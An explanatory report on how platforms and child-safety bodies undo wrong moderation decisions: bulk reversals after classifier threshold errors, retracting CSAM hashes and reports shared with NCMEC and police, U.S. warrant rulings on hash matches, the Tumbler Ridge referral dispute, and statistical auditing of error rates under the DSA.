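Meta seems to have made more progress at stopping faulty entries than at undoing the damage they caused. It was still working on guidance for restoring posts already removed because of a wrong entry, and still finding out how often users needed a corrected notice after an enforcement decision. The public has no figures to check progress on either. The company had declined by policy to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would confuse readers without context.

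### Undoing thousands of decisions at once

A bad bank entry repeats one mistake on copies of one file. A faulty model or threshold can misclassify thousands of unrelated files, so a search for matching hashes won't find them.

A company can cause this kind of problem deliberately. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the thresholds at which software removed content from Israel and Gaza under several policies. The Oversight Board found that the change caught more violations but also removed a great deal of harmless content about the conflict. In one case, software removed a video of a strike in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score and without human review.

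As an example of a bulk reversal, suppose a video platform automatically removes posts that score 0.90 or more on its terrorism classifier. On 1 October an engineer mistakenly lowers the threshold to 0.80, and nobody notices until 10 October, after the software has removed 50,000 posts. Because the platform stored the score and configuration number for each removal, it can group the posts by score and have people check a random sample from each group.

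| Score | Posts removed | Harmless (estimate) | Terrorist material (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to below 0.85 | 12,000 | 11,400 | 600 |
| 0.85 to below 0.90 | 8,000 | 5,600 | 2,400 |
| 0.90 and above | 30,000 | 3,000 | 27,000 |

The wrong threshold affected only the 20,000 posts that scored below 0.90, and about 17,000 of those are harmless. If the platform had stored only dates, it could not separate these 20,000 posts from the other 30,000. Restoring all 50,000 would put about 30,000 pieces of terrorist material back online. Restoring only the 20,000 would still republish about 3,000 pieces that were correctly removed despite the wrong threshold.

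For material this serious, people have to review all 20,000 posts. At three minutes each, this takes 1,000 hours, or a five-day week for 25 reviewers. They should start with the lowest-scoring posts, where 19 out of 20 are harmless, so that as many users as possible get their posts back early. If the classifier were for spam, the platform could reasonably restore the lowest-scoring group without review and accept wrongly restoring 600 posts.

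In the meantime, the platform can reopen accounts it closed only because of these posts, while keeping the posts hidden and blocking new uploads. The owners can then reach their contacts and older videos. The reviewers should leave out posts that the platform also removed for another reason, such as an official order. They should include posts whose owners lost an appeal during those ten days, since an appeal reviewer may have trusted the same score.

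A faulty model is harder to correct, because the stored scores are unreliable. The platform can list the files that the faulty version removed, run a corrected model on the stored copies and send any that now score below the threshold to reviewers. It can't do this for files it has already deleted.

Mistakes that leave posts online also need to be corrected. If the engineer had set the threshold too high, at 0.95, posts scoring between 0.90 and 0.95 would have stayed online. The platform could find them later only if it had kept scores for posts it did not remove, and operators may see little reason to store those scores.

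Appeals would uncover only some of these errors, because many people never appeal. After Instagram's software removed a post about breast cancer symptoms, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals and reverse the mistakes. According to the Board, Meta reported doing this or described it as existing practice, but published nothing to show it.

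### What a reversal cannot bring back

The police cartoon had been viewed only three times when Meta removed it, so its author lost little reach during the month it was gone. But if a video from a war is restored after a month, the public debate it belonged to may be over, even if the platform shows it as a new post. Reducing a post's visibility can do the same damage without the author noticing, since the post is still on their page and they may never learn why few people saw it.

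The permanent loss of a deleted archive is the easiest harm for a company to prevent. When a company closes an account, it should hide the contents at once and delete them only after the time for appeals has passed. A company that accepts appeals for six months but deletes files after 30 days would return an empty account to anyone who won an appeal in the third month. Delaying deletion means the company keeps intimate material for longer, so the hidden files need the same protection as the sealed photograph.

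A company also cannot restore a reputation. If the parent had shared the album with colleagues who then found a notice about child safety in its place, reopening the account would not change what they suspect. A neutral message, such as "This album is not available", avoids some of that harm, at least until someone has decided the appeal.

Temporary restrictions during a review, such as a read-only account, help for the same reason. Meta has a programme that gives some users' posts an extra review, and the Board proposed hiding potentially severe violations behind a notice during that review. Meta objected that users would see the notice, delete the post before anyone reviewed it and so escape a strike. This problem is real but seems solvable, because a platform can keep a copy when its software first flags the post and issue the strike after the review, even if the user has deleted the post.

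Human review before the first action reduces the need for reversals. After the breast cancer case, Meta improved how its software recognises such posts. In 30 days in early 2023, this contributed to 2,500 more pieces of content going to human reviewers instead of being removed automatically. Meta also began warning users who are about to post something that may break a rule, so that they can edit it first. More than 100 million pieces of content triggered this warning over 12 weeks that year. Such warnings are sensible for insults in comments but would be a mistake for suspected child abuse, because they would show offenders what the classifier detects.

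### Whether an undo button encourages carelessness

If a company can restore anything within minutes, its managers may set a lower threshold and rely on appeals to correct the mistakes. Meta's temporary thresholds in October 2023 are consistent with this concern, although nobody has shown that the ability to restore posts influenced the decision.

Most wrongly removed posts may stay offline even if nearly every appeal succeeds, because many users may not appeal. If software wrongly removes 1,000 posts, one owner in ten appeals and 98% of those appeals succeed, 98 posts return and 902 stay offline. This weakens the usual argument for a lower removal threshold, which is that each wrongful removal is a small loss because the user can get the post back. A company should therefore choose its threshold as if nobody would appeal, and treat successful appeals as evidence of errors.

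Charging the team that chose the threshold for the cost of reversals, including reviewers' hours, would be more effective than making decisions permanent. On the invented video platform, the team that changed the threshold would have to pay for 1,000 hours of review. Making decisions permanent would be a poor remedy because the people who make the mistakes would not suffer the consequences and would still work under time pressure. The two-reviewer rule for Meta's bank was meant to prevent mistakes, but the cartoon got in anyway.

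## How to correct copies and reports held by other organisations

By 18 September the cloud company has withdrawn its findings about the rash photograph and reopened the account, but NCMEC still has the report of 14 September and the BKA has a copy. Neither organisation has access to the company's records, so both will keep working from the original report until somebody tells them about the mistake. In the record shown earlier, the company did not share the photograph's hash through NCMEC. If it had, other companies would also hold the hash and could close accounts because of it.

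None of these recipients has to agree with the company. NCMEC uses the American definition of child pornography, the BKA applies German criminal law, and another platform may ban the picture under its own terms. The cloud company changed its mind because it believed a paediatrician's letter, but a German investigator may reasonably want to call the practice before accepting it. A correction therefore tells the recipients that the sender no longer stands by its finding, and why. The sender cannot delete their copies remotely, and the recipients have to reconsider their own decisions.

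### Correcting a shared hash list

Rottier and colleagues point out that providers share hashes worldwide, so a single false positive can spread to detection systems far from its source. At the consortium they call organisation B, members add hashes without a fixed review procedure, but any member can flag a hash it considers mislabelled and ask for a re-review. This safeguard applies only after the hash has been shared, so it depends on members noticing errors and reporting them.

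NCMEC runs a service through which companies and hotlines share hashes. According to NCMEC's *Overview*, members can vote on each other's entries and must give a reason from a list when they vote one down. Each vote applies to one type of hash, which helps to separate two kinds of error. Every hash of a harmless picture is wrong, but if a picture does show abuse and its perceptual hash also matches a harmless one, a member can vote down the perceptual hash and leave the exact hash alone.

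A downvote records a member's opinion but doesn't remove the entry, because members can retract only their own entries. NCMEC, as the operator, can presumably step in. A member also needs to have seen a matching file to judge whether a hash is wrong. A platform that trusts the list enough to delete every match automatically will never find out about a wrong hash, so it won't help correct the list.

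The cloud company can retract the entry for the rash photograph because it submitted the entry itself. The other members do not receive an alert when it does. As NCMEC's *Usage Recommendations* explains, each member keeps its own copy of the data and periodically asks for everything that has changed since its last query. NCMEC considers intervals between ten minutes and a day reasonable. If the cloud company retracts the entry at 15:00 on 18 September, a member that asks every ten minutes can stop matching the photograph by 15:10, while one that asks daily at 14:00 will go on matching it for another 23 hours.

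Some copies can survive much longer than that:

- The notice of a deleted entry contains the submitting member, the entry number and the time, but no hash. A company that stored only the hashes cannot tell which one to remove.
- Every entry belongs to the member that submitted it. If a second company has submitted the same photograph, its entry stays when the first company retracts its own.
- A member can hide its entries from others instead of retracting them. The service does not tell the others that this has happened, so they may keep using their copies.
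- The hash may have travelled by another route. The IWF offers its PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform and also directly to its own members, according to IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, so it has to correct both.

Even a perfect retraction only stops future matches. If another company closed the grandmother's account on 16 September because of the hash, it still has to search its records for the entry number and review her case again. It has little reason to do so, because the deletion notice doesn't show whether the submitting company was correcting a grave mistake or just removing a duplicate. NCMEC already requires a reason for a downvote, and requiring one for a retraction would help recipients identify which old matches to reopen.

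### An outside audit of NCMEC's list

The hashes that NCMEC creates itself have had an unusually thorough check. In 2023 it hired Concentrix, a customer service company that also moderates content, to review the images and videos behind them. Concentrix (2024) reports that its nine moderators went through all 538,922 unique files instead of taking a sample. Each file got two separate reviews, in which a moderator agreed or disagreed that it met the federal definition of child pornography. They raised 59 exceptions:

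| Finding | Files |
|---|---|
| Did not meet the federal definition | 50 |
| Cartoon or anime that did not meet the definition | 5 |
| Damaged video that would not play | 2 |
| Sexual content, but unclear whether it showed a child or an adult | 2 |

NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 in less than five business days.

That is about one exception in 9,100 files, which is strong evidence that NCMEC's list does not contain many gross errors, such as holiday snapshots. It is weaker evidence about borderline ages and poses. The audit took eight weeks, and the moderators spent 40–65% of their working time reviewing. Assuming eight-hour days, the nine moderators had about four to six seconds for each of their more than a million reviews, and 60% of the files were videos. They also knew that NCMEC had already classified every file as abuse, and the Dutch police experiment suggests that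 reviewers who can see an earlier answer agree with it more often.

The audit did not cover hashes that other members submit to the sharing service, so it would have missed the rash photograph. Concentrix also does not report how many user files had matched the 59 entries before NCMEC removed them, or whether anyone followed up with those users.

### Withdrawing a report

Companies can retract reports as well as hashes, even in large numbers. In 2025, Amazon sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports about AI training data. People then reviewed the material and confirmed only 4,376 items as CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports (99.6%), which made up about 5% of all the reports NCMEC received that year.

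The reports on files from the public web were easy to retract because no customer had lost an account over them. The report about the parent is harder to retract because it names a person and the police already have it. If NCMEC only marks its own copy as withdrawn, the BKA's copy stays unchanged, so the correction has to reach every organisation that received the report.

OpenAI already sends NCMEC supplemental reports in addition to first reports, and it could presumably send corrections the same way. Each correction would need to include the first report's number, because without it the recipient could easily mistake a second report about the same parent for a second offence.

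### Whether a person opened the file

A report should also let its next reader judge how far to rely on it, and many do not. According to NCMEC's *Briefly*, the organisation labelled about half of all reports in 2023, some 18 million, as "informational", up from 37% in 2021. Some police agencies have stopped accepting informational reports, and fuller reports would reduce the need for this label.

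In the United States, whether anyone at the company looked at the file before reporting it has direct legal consequences. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before a search, but it does not restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant if they learn nothing new. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in 1984 to a parcel that FedEx employees had opened. It is harder to apply to a hash match, because software has compared two codes and nobody has opened the user's file.

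Five appeal courts have issued conflicting rulings on exact matches that no employee had viewed, which the D.C. Circuit describes in *United States v. Johnson* (2026).

| Appeal court | Case | Do the police need a warrant to open the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick*, 2018 | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller*, 2020 | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson*, 2021 | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher*, 2024 | Yes |
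| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers*, 2026 | Yes |

The argument against requiring a warrant is that an employee has already viewed an identical file, so the officer learns nothing new by opening this one. Courts that require a warrant focus on the user's own file. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an officer opened images attached to a man's emails after Google's software had flagged them. Nobody at Google had opened them, so the officer went further than Google had, according to Inside Privacy (2021). The Second Circuit reached the same result for an image from a Gmail account in *United States v. Maher* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Cloud File Search Needs Warrant, Circuit Says in Widening Split* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit compared files in private cloud storage to papers in a filing cabinet.

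*Johnson*, decided on 31 July 2026, involved 19 reports covering about 220 files. Google's software had sent the reports with a note that no Google employee had viewed the files. NCMEC's computers passed the reports on, also without human review, and a detective in Washington opened three or four of the videos. A prosecutor then had him apply for a warrant to view the reported files. The magistrate judge refused to sign it because he thought no warrant was necessary, and the detective opened the rest.

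The appeal court assumed, without deciding, that the detective's first look had been unlawful, but allowed the evidence because he had later relied in good faith on the judge's answer. Google's tool for videos also flags slightly altered copies and partial matches, and the court knew of no ruling that had extended the private search doctrine to inexact matches.

Courts allowed the evidence in *Johnson* and *Lowers* despite the missing warrant, and Bloomberg Law's *Child-Porn Image-Matching Search Flouts Constitution, Court Says* (2024) reports that the Second Circuit also refused to exclude it in *Maher*. But as the rules become clearer, officers in those regions will find it harder to argue that they made an honest mistake. If a report leaves out who viewed what, the police could then lose a conviction in a case of real abuse.

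The company should record separately for each file whether an employee viewed it. In *United States v. Lowers*, Google reported 156 images, of which an employee had just viewed 31, while the other 125 were hash matches. A single "viewed" box for the whole report would have been wrong for one of these groups. The entry should also distinguish this user's file from the older file on the list, and an exact match from a similar one. In a 2025 Second Circuit case, a defendant named Young wanted a hearing on whether a Facebook employee had viewed the photograph in the report about him. Recording the employee's staff number and the time of viewing would help answer that question.

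American warrant rules do not bind the BKA, but the same entry helps its officers too. It shows that a reviewer opened the rash photograph at 09:21. The entry for the grandmother's copy might read only "not viewed; exact match with entry 118204-D", so the officers would know that the suspicion against her depends entirely on an earlier decision about somebody else.

### Why "not criminal" does not mean "wrongly classified"

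In 2024, 48% of the tips the BKA received from NCMEC were not criminally relevant in Germany. This figure is not the platforms' error rate, partly because national laws differ.

| Possible reason for closing a case | What it implies about the platform's classification |
|---|---|
| The picture is legal in Germany but reportable in the United States | It may have been right under American law |
| The report does not identify anybody | Nothing |
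| An intruder used the account | It may be right about the picture and wrong about the user |
| The person who sent the picture is too young to prosecute | It may well have been right |
| The picture has a medical purpose | The suspicion of abuse was wrong, though a nudity rule may still apply |

Amazon's 99.6% is a different kind of figure because its own reviewers looked at the files and rejected the classification. If police send a platform only the word "closed", the platform cannot tell which of these rows applies. A short reason would let it reopen an innocent user's account in one case and keep a correctly listed hash in another.

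The same distinction matters when a cleared user asks for the account back. Suppose German prosecutors close the parent's case before the company has decided the appeal, and the parent sends the company the prosecutors' letter. If the prosecutors found a medical purpose, the company has to reconsider the account closure and the report, but not the removal under its nudity rule. If they merely lacked evidence, their letter is of little use to the company, which should judge the appeal on the paediatrician's letter instead.

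### The report that OpenAI did not send

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. No other organisation had a report to correct or question, so this mistake, if it was one, stayed inside the company.

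In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, gives the company's account. Software flagged the user in June 2025, and people then decided whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account for breaking the policy but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed.

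Who made the decision is in dispute. Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided against it. British Columbia is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. It alleges that the reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership declined (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting' school*, 2026). OpenAI had not yet responded to the complaint. A record made in June 2025 of the reviewers' recommendation, the threshold and who made the final decision would do much to settle the dispute.

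Outsiders have had trouble getting such records. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI would not give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history, B.C. attorney general*). OpenAI did share them with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting. The province's privacy commissioner asked for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The commissioner is mainly investigating how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour, so even a full set of documents might not explain why nobody called the police.

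OpenAI has changed its procedure since the account closed. Its criteria now allow for users who pose a risk without mentioning a target, method or time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promises direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's software. She writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today.

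Those changes apply to future cases. If the old threshold was too high, other accounts that OpenAI closed under it may also warrant a referral, but the letter contains no promise to re-examine them. OpenAI could start with accounts it closed for violence where at least one reviewer wanted to call the police, if it recorded the reviewers' opinions.

Lowering the threshold for referring users to the police also harms innocent people. Most people who describe violence to a chatbot will never commit any, and some of them are writing a thriller or asking for help. If two of a thousand flagged users were planning an attack, referring all of them would send the police to 998 others. One terrible missed case shows the harm of staying silent, but not how many harmless people a looser rule would expose, and OpenAI's letter doesn't estimate that number. A company that refers more people to the police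 therefore needs a better way to withdraw referrals.

The choice remains largely the company's own. American law requires OpenAI to report child abuse material, and it sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Its privacy policy in June 2025 allowed but did not require it to inform the authorities of threats of violence. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold. Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2026, would require AI chatbot companies to act responsibly and would set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking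 as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026).

### An agreement on corrections

The law says a good deal about sending reports and much less about taking them back. The organisations can fill that gap by agreeing on a procedure before the first mistake. For the rash photograph, the agreement could work like this:

| Term | What the organisations agree | The rash photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Shared decision identifier | Every report, hash and correction carries the sender's decision number, and every recipient adds its own | 118204-C for the report and 118204-D for the hash, with NCMEC's receipt number and the BKA's case number |
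| Standard applied | The sender names the rule, the evidence and any human check | Apparent CSAM under American law; one reviewer opened the file and saw no messages |
| Correction notice | The sender explains what it withdraws, why, and what still stands | Report and hash withdrawn because of a medical purpose; removal under the nudity rule stands |
| Deadline | One working day to send the notice, then five to act on it | Notice by Monday 21 September, answers by 28 September |
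| Acknowledgement | Recipients confirm that they have reconsidered their copy and passed the notice on | NCMEC confirms that it has told the BKA; the BKA confirms that the notice is in its file |
| Named contact | Each organisation names a person and a deputy who can change the record | The company's appeals lead, an NCMEC analyst and a BKA officer |

Five working days seems realistic for a hash list, since NCMEC needed less than that to remove the 59 exceptions from the audit. The police may need longer to finish their own checks, but they can add the notice to the file on the day it arrives. Their acknowledgement should not reveal whether they are investigating, so the agreement should ask them only to confirm that the notice has reached whoever handles the case.

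The company's notice to NCMEC could read:

> We withdraw report 118204-C of 14 September 2026. A second employee examined the image on 18 September and accepted a paediatrician's letter showing that a parent took it for a medical appointment. We did not call the paediatrician's practice. We no longer consider the image apparent CSAM, although it still breaks our own rule on nudity. We have also retracted the hash, entry 118204-D. Please send this notice to everyone who received the report, and confirm by 28 September that you have done so.

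The sentence about the practice lets the police decide whether to make the call themselves. Companies that received only the hash don't need to know about a child's rash, and the law restricts what the cloud company may tell them about the report. A retraction with the entry number and the reason "wrongly classified" is enough for them to delete the hash and reopen any decision that relied on it.

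The BKA should also be able to send corrections to the company, under the same identifier, once doing so no longer endangers the investigation. For example, it may find that an intruder uploaded a picture, or that a picture the company dismissed belongs to a known series of abuse images.

A written notice can arrive too late, because the police may search a family's home within days of receiving a report. When a company withdraws a report that names a person, its contact should therefore phone NCMEC and the police the same day and send the notice afterwards.

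## How to measure errors and audit the system

The mistake about the rash photograph was discovered only because the parent appealed. A company has to recheck a random sample of decisions to find out how often it makes such mistakes.

Suppose a platform promised that at most 3% of its removals would be wrong, then removed one million posts. An auditor checks a random sample of 1,000 removals against the platform's rules and finds 20 mistakes, or 2%. Another random sample of 1,000 might have contained 14 mistakes or 27, so the auditor calculates a 95% confidence interval to account for this variation. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true error rate. Here the interval runs from 1.3% to 3.1%, and because it extends above 3%, the auditor can't say whether the platform kept its promise.

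So close to the limit, the choice of formula matters. With *p* as the error rate in the sample and *n* as the sample size, the usual shortcut is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

It gives 1.1% to 2.9% and would wrongly clear the platform, because the shortcut is unreliable when errors are rare. The wider interval above comes from Wilson's formula, where *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

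If the auditor checked 4,000 removals and found 80 mistakes, the interval would shrink to 1.6% to 2.5%, and the platform would have met its limit. Halving the interval's width requires checking about four times as many removals.

A larger sample reduces only the effect of chance. If the auditor misreads the nudity rule the same way the platform's reviewers do, she will approve their mistakes however many files she checks. Using a language model to check the sample carries the same risk. Kath and colleagues cite tests in which some models consistently labelled too little content as abusive and others too much. Those were older models, but an auditor should still test any model against human judgements before relying on it.

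### Why one error rate is not enough

An acceptable overall rate can hide a terrible one in a small group, as in this invented example:

| Kind of removal | Removals | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 990,000 | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| Child safety | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% |

Real platforms have a similar mixture. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compiled Instagram's reports under the Digital Services Act. Between October 2023 and March 2024, Instagram removed 37.0 million items, including 29.6 million for spam and about 146,000 for child sexual exploitation. A random sample of 1,000 removals would contain about 800 for spam and only about four for child sexual exploitation, the category where a mistake does the most harm.

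The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample for each kind of harm and for each language, and weight the results by group size if she needs an overall rate. If 1% of removals are in Maltese, a general sample of 1,000 removals contains about ten Maltese ones. If a quarter of Maltese removals were wrong, she would still have a 6% chance of finding no mistakes in those ten.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If each group has a 2.5% chance of appearing to exceed the limit through bad luck, the chance that at least one of 20 groups does so is about 40%. The auditor should check a suspicious group again with a fresh sample before accusing anybody.

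### Searching for what the software missed

A platform can list the files it removed but not the prohibited files it missed. On the hypothetical platform with 100 million uploads, the classifier missed 50 prohibited files among the almost 100 million it did not flag. Reviewers would have to open about two million unflagged files to find one of them, and 40 million to find the 20 or so needed for a rough estimate. Most of the files they opened would be users' private pictures.

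The company can narrow the search by score. Suppose that 30 of the 50 missed files scored between 0.80 and 0.90, together with 30,000 harmless ones. Reviewers checking that range would find about one miss per thousand files, which is feasible. But they would not find prohibited files that scored 0.05, where the classifier's score is most wrong.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes samples drawn before a platform moderates content from samples drawn afterwards. A sample from before moderation is drawn from everything users uploaded, so an auditor can look for both wrong removals and misses. Researchers outside the platform usually have access only to what is still online, so they may find misses but not wrongly removed posts. The EU's detailed rules for DSA audits require auditors to justify the size of their samples and how they drew them.

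Outsiders can also test how platforms respond to reports. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that YouTube consistently removed only about a third of reported content. Such a test depends on the campaigners' view of what is illegal, and it misses posts that nobody reported.

### What successful appeals prove

Sampling is expensive, and platforms can always dispute whether a sample was representative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) proposes a check that needs no sample. All three authors work at Meta, and the paper is theoretical, with no data from any platform.

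The number of appeals a platform grants because the original removal was wrong is a minimum for its number of wrong removals. For example, if a platform removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal because they were wrong, its error rate is at least 4.7%, which exceeds a 3% limit on wrong removals.

People who appeal differ from typical users. They may be more confident or have more to lose, so nobody can work out the overall error rate from their cases. But 47,000 is still the minimum number of mistakes, because any that users didn't appeal would add to the total.

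Some reversals may be unjustified, for example because a reviewer gave in to an angry customer. If *D* is the number of removals, *R* the number of reversals, *b* the limit and *ε* the share of reversals that were unjustified, the platform has missed its limit whenever

(1 − *ε*) × *R*/*D* > *b*.

In the example, 30,000 genuine mistakes would just reach the limit, so the finding is wrong only if more than 17,000 of the 47,000 reversals (36.2%) were unjustified. To dispute the finding, a platform would have to claim that it wrongly granted more than a third of its successful appeals.

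The platform can also run this check before all the appeals are in, because the number of reversals can only rise. A platform that will end up with 47,000 reversals passes 30,000 after about 64% of them, and one that will end up with 150,000 passes it after 20%.

The argument holds only under these conditions:

- **Same removals.** Every reversal must belong to one of the million removals, and each removal may count only once. If the platform counts all appeals granted between April and June, some will concern posts it removed in March.
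- **Same evidence.** The appeal reviewer must have decided on what was available the first time.
- **Same standard.** The rule and the strictness must not have changed. Posts restored out of goodwill or under a newer policy do not count.
- **A limit set beforehand.** The platform must have fixed the 3% before it knew the results, and meant it to apply to these removals.

The parent's appeal would not count, because the paediatrician's letter was new evidence. This is a serious weakness for child safety, where the facts that clear someone are often missing from the image. The check works much better for mistakes like the Colombian police cartoon, where a second look at the same image was enough to find the error.

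Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely cause of an alarm, so an auditor should rule them out first. For example, a table of restored posts may mix successful appeals with thousands of posts that engineers put back after a software fault. If the company can't match its reversals to its removals at all, the auditor should report that as a finding, because the company can't identify which decisions its published error rate covers.

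### A ceiling on recall

Reports from users and hotlines can reveal misses in the same way. Each post that the platform left online and later removed after a report, on the same evidence and under the same rule, is a confirmed miss. Recall, the share of prohibited posts that the platform found by itself, can therefore be no higher than

correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses).

Suppose the platform with a million removals has 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was correct, its recall was at most 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 wrong removals lowers this ceiling to 87.2%. A platform that had promised 95% has clearly failed, even if most users never report anything. (Some of the later removals may themselves be mistakes, which would raise the ceiling slightly.)

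This calculation goes wrong if the auditor overlooks another system that removes the same kind of content. If a separate hash-matching tool correctly removed two million more posts, the ceiling would rise from 87.2% to 95.5%, and the platform might have kept its promise after all. The auditor has to list every way the platform removes such content before she computes the ceiling.

### Why a quiet result proves nothing

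Suppose 60,000 of the million removals (6%) are wrong, twice the limit. If owners appeal one in ten of these removals and 98% of the appeals succeed, the platform reverses 5,880 removals, or 0.6% of the million, and the check raises no alarm.

Some checks cannot reveal a high error rate. For example, if users can appeal only 20,000 of a million removals, the reversal rate cannot exceed 2%, however bad the decisions were. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report results from such checks as "uninformative" and to decide in advance when that label applies. Otherwise, a platform could present a test it could not fail as evidence that its decisions were sound.

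A platform can also avoid triggering the alarm by refusing more appeals. If it grants 25,000 instead of 47,000, the minimum error rate drops from 4.7% to 2.5%, below the limit, but 22,000 more people are left with a wrong decision. When the number of successful appeals falls, an auditor should therefore re-examine a sample of refused appeals before accepting the drop as an improvement.

Comparing reversals with an audit sample is a useful test of the measurements, but it can't show whether the platform moderates well. The sample of 1,000 implied at most about 31,000 wrong removals, well below the 47,000 reversals, so the two measurements contradict each other. The sample may have been unlucky or biased, or the reversals may belong to a different set of removals. If moderation gets worse and the audit measures this correctly, the audit's upper estimate rises too, and the comparison doesn't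 reveal the decline.

### What platforms must publish

Article 15 of the DSA requires all but small providers to publish reports on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools. Very large platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. Regulation 2024/2835 has required platforms to use common templates since July 2025. In these templates, platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of automatic removals and the method used to calculate them.

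Neither the DSA nor the templates define how to measure accuracy. A platform could check a random sample, or it could count every removal that nobody overturned as correct. With 47,000 reversals in a million removals, the second method gives an accuracy of 95.3%. If the platform granted only 25,000 appeals, the figure would rise to 97.5%, even if it had made just as many mistakes. Successful appeals therefore can't serve as an independent check on the published figure, because it is calculated from them.

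Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA also does not require platforms to declare a target in advance. A platform can therefore report a precision of 94% without having set a target for that figure to meet. No platform has to publish a limit like the 3% in their example, and without one the check cannot be applied.

They suggest that platforms publish such a target for each clearly defined group of decisions. One objection is that a platform would choose a target it was certain to meet. Requiring it to publish the target it uses internally, and to explain any change, would make this harder, though a regulator would need access to internal documents to enforce the rule. Setting targets for every language and kind of harm would be a heavy burden, so it would be sensible to start with decisions that close accounts or lead to police reports.

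The first reports on the new templates cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected them for eight large services. These are some of the platforms' own figures for automated moderation:

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
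| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's row shows why accuracy is nearly useless for rare content. Its software apparently missed almost half of what it should have caught, yet its accuracy rounds to 100% because most posts are harmless and the software didn't flag them. On the hypothetical platform with 1,000 prohibited files in 100 million, software that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

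At face value, YouTube's recall means its software caught about one in 670 violating items. YouTube may have counted misses differently from the other platforms, and it reports a recall of 99.96% for ads. The table is not a reliable way to rank the platforms without knowing how each one produced its figures.

The language figures are even less complete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, which is of little use for assessing minority languages, such as Hungarian in Romania. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content. Pinterest did not report by language or country, and Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn.

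### Two reports about the same decisions

Outsiders who can't see a platform's decisions can still check whether its publications are consistent. Very large platforms report their decisions individually in the European Commission's public database and as totals in their transparency reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for the second half of 2025.

| Decisions | Public database | Transparency report |
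|---|---|---|
| Facebook, on its own initiative | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Snapchat, on its own initiative | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, on its own initiative, without ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat, after notices of illegal content | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| X, after notices of illegal content | None | 388,095 |

The own-initiative rows cover only breaches of the platforms' terms. Differences of a few per cent could come from timing, but Snapchat and YouTube must have counted different things in the two places or failed to submit most of their decisions. The comparison can't show which happened, or whether any removal was wrong. But a researcher who relied on the database would miss almost all of YouTube's own-initiative removals of user content.

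The platforms also describe automation inconsistently. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but labelled no decisions in the database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its entries as made without automation, although it had made the decisions on the same day users created the content. This label could affect whether someone like the parent can demand human review, so it should not differ between a company's transparency report and the database.

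The earlier Instagram study by Sekwenz and colleagues shows what such checks can find within a single service. They looked for three kinds of consistency:

- **Within one report.** In Instagram's first report, 71.4 million of 76.3 million removals did not belong to any named category. Most were probably spam, since spam got its own category in the next report, but readers had to guess.
- **Between reports and the database.** Instagram reported 18.0 million account closures for April to September 2024, while the database contained 12.6 million. In the following report the gap reversed, with 18.5 million reported and 23.7 million in the database.
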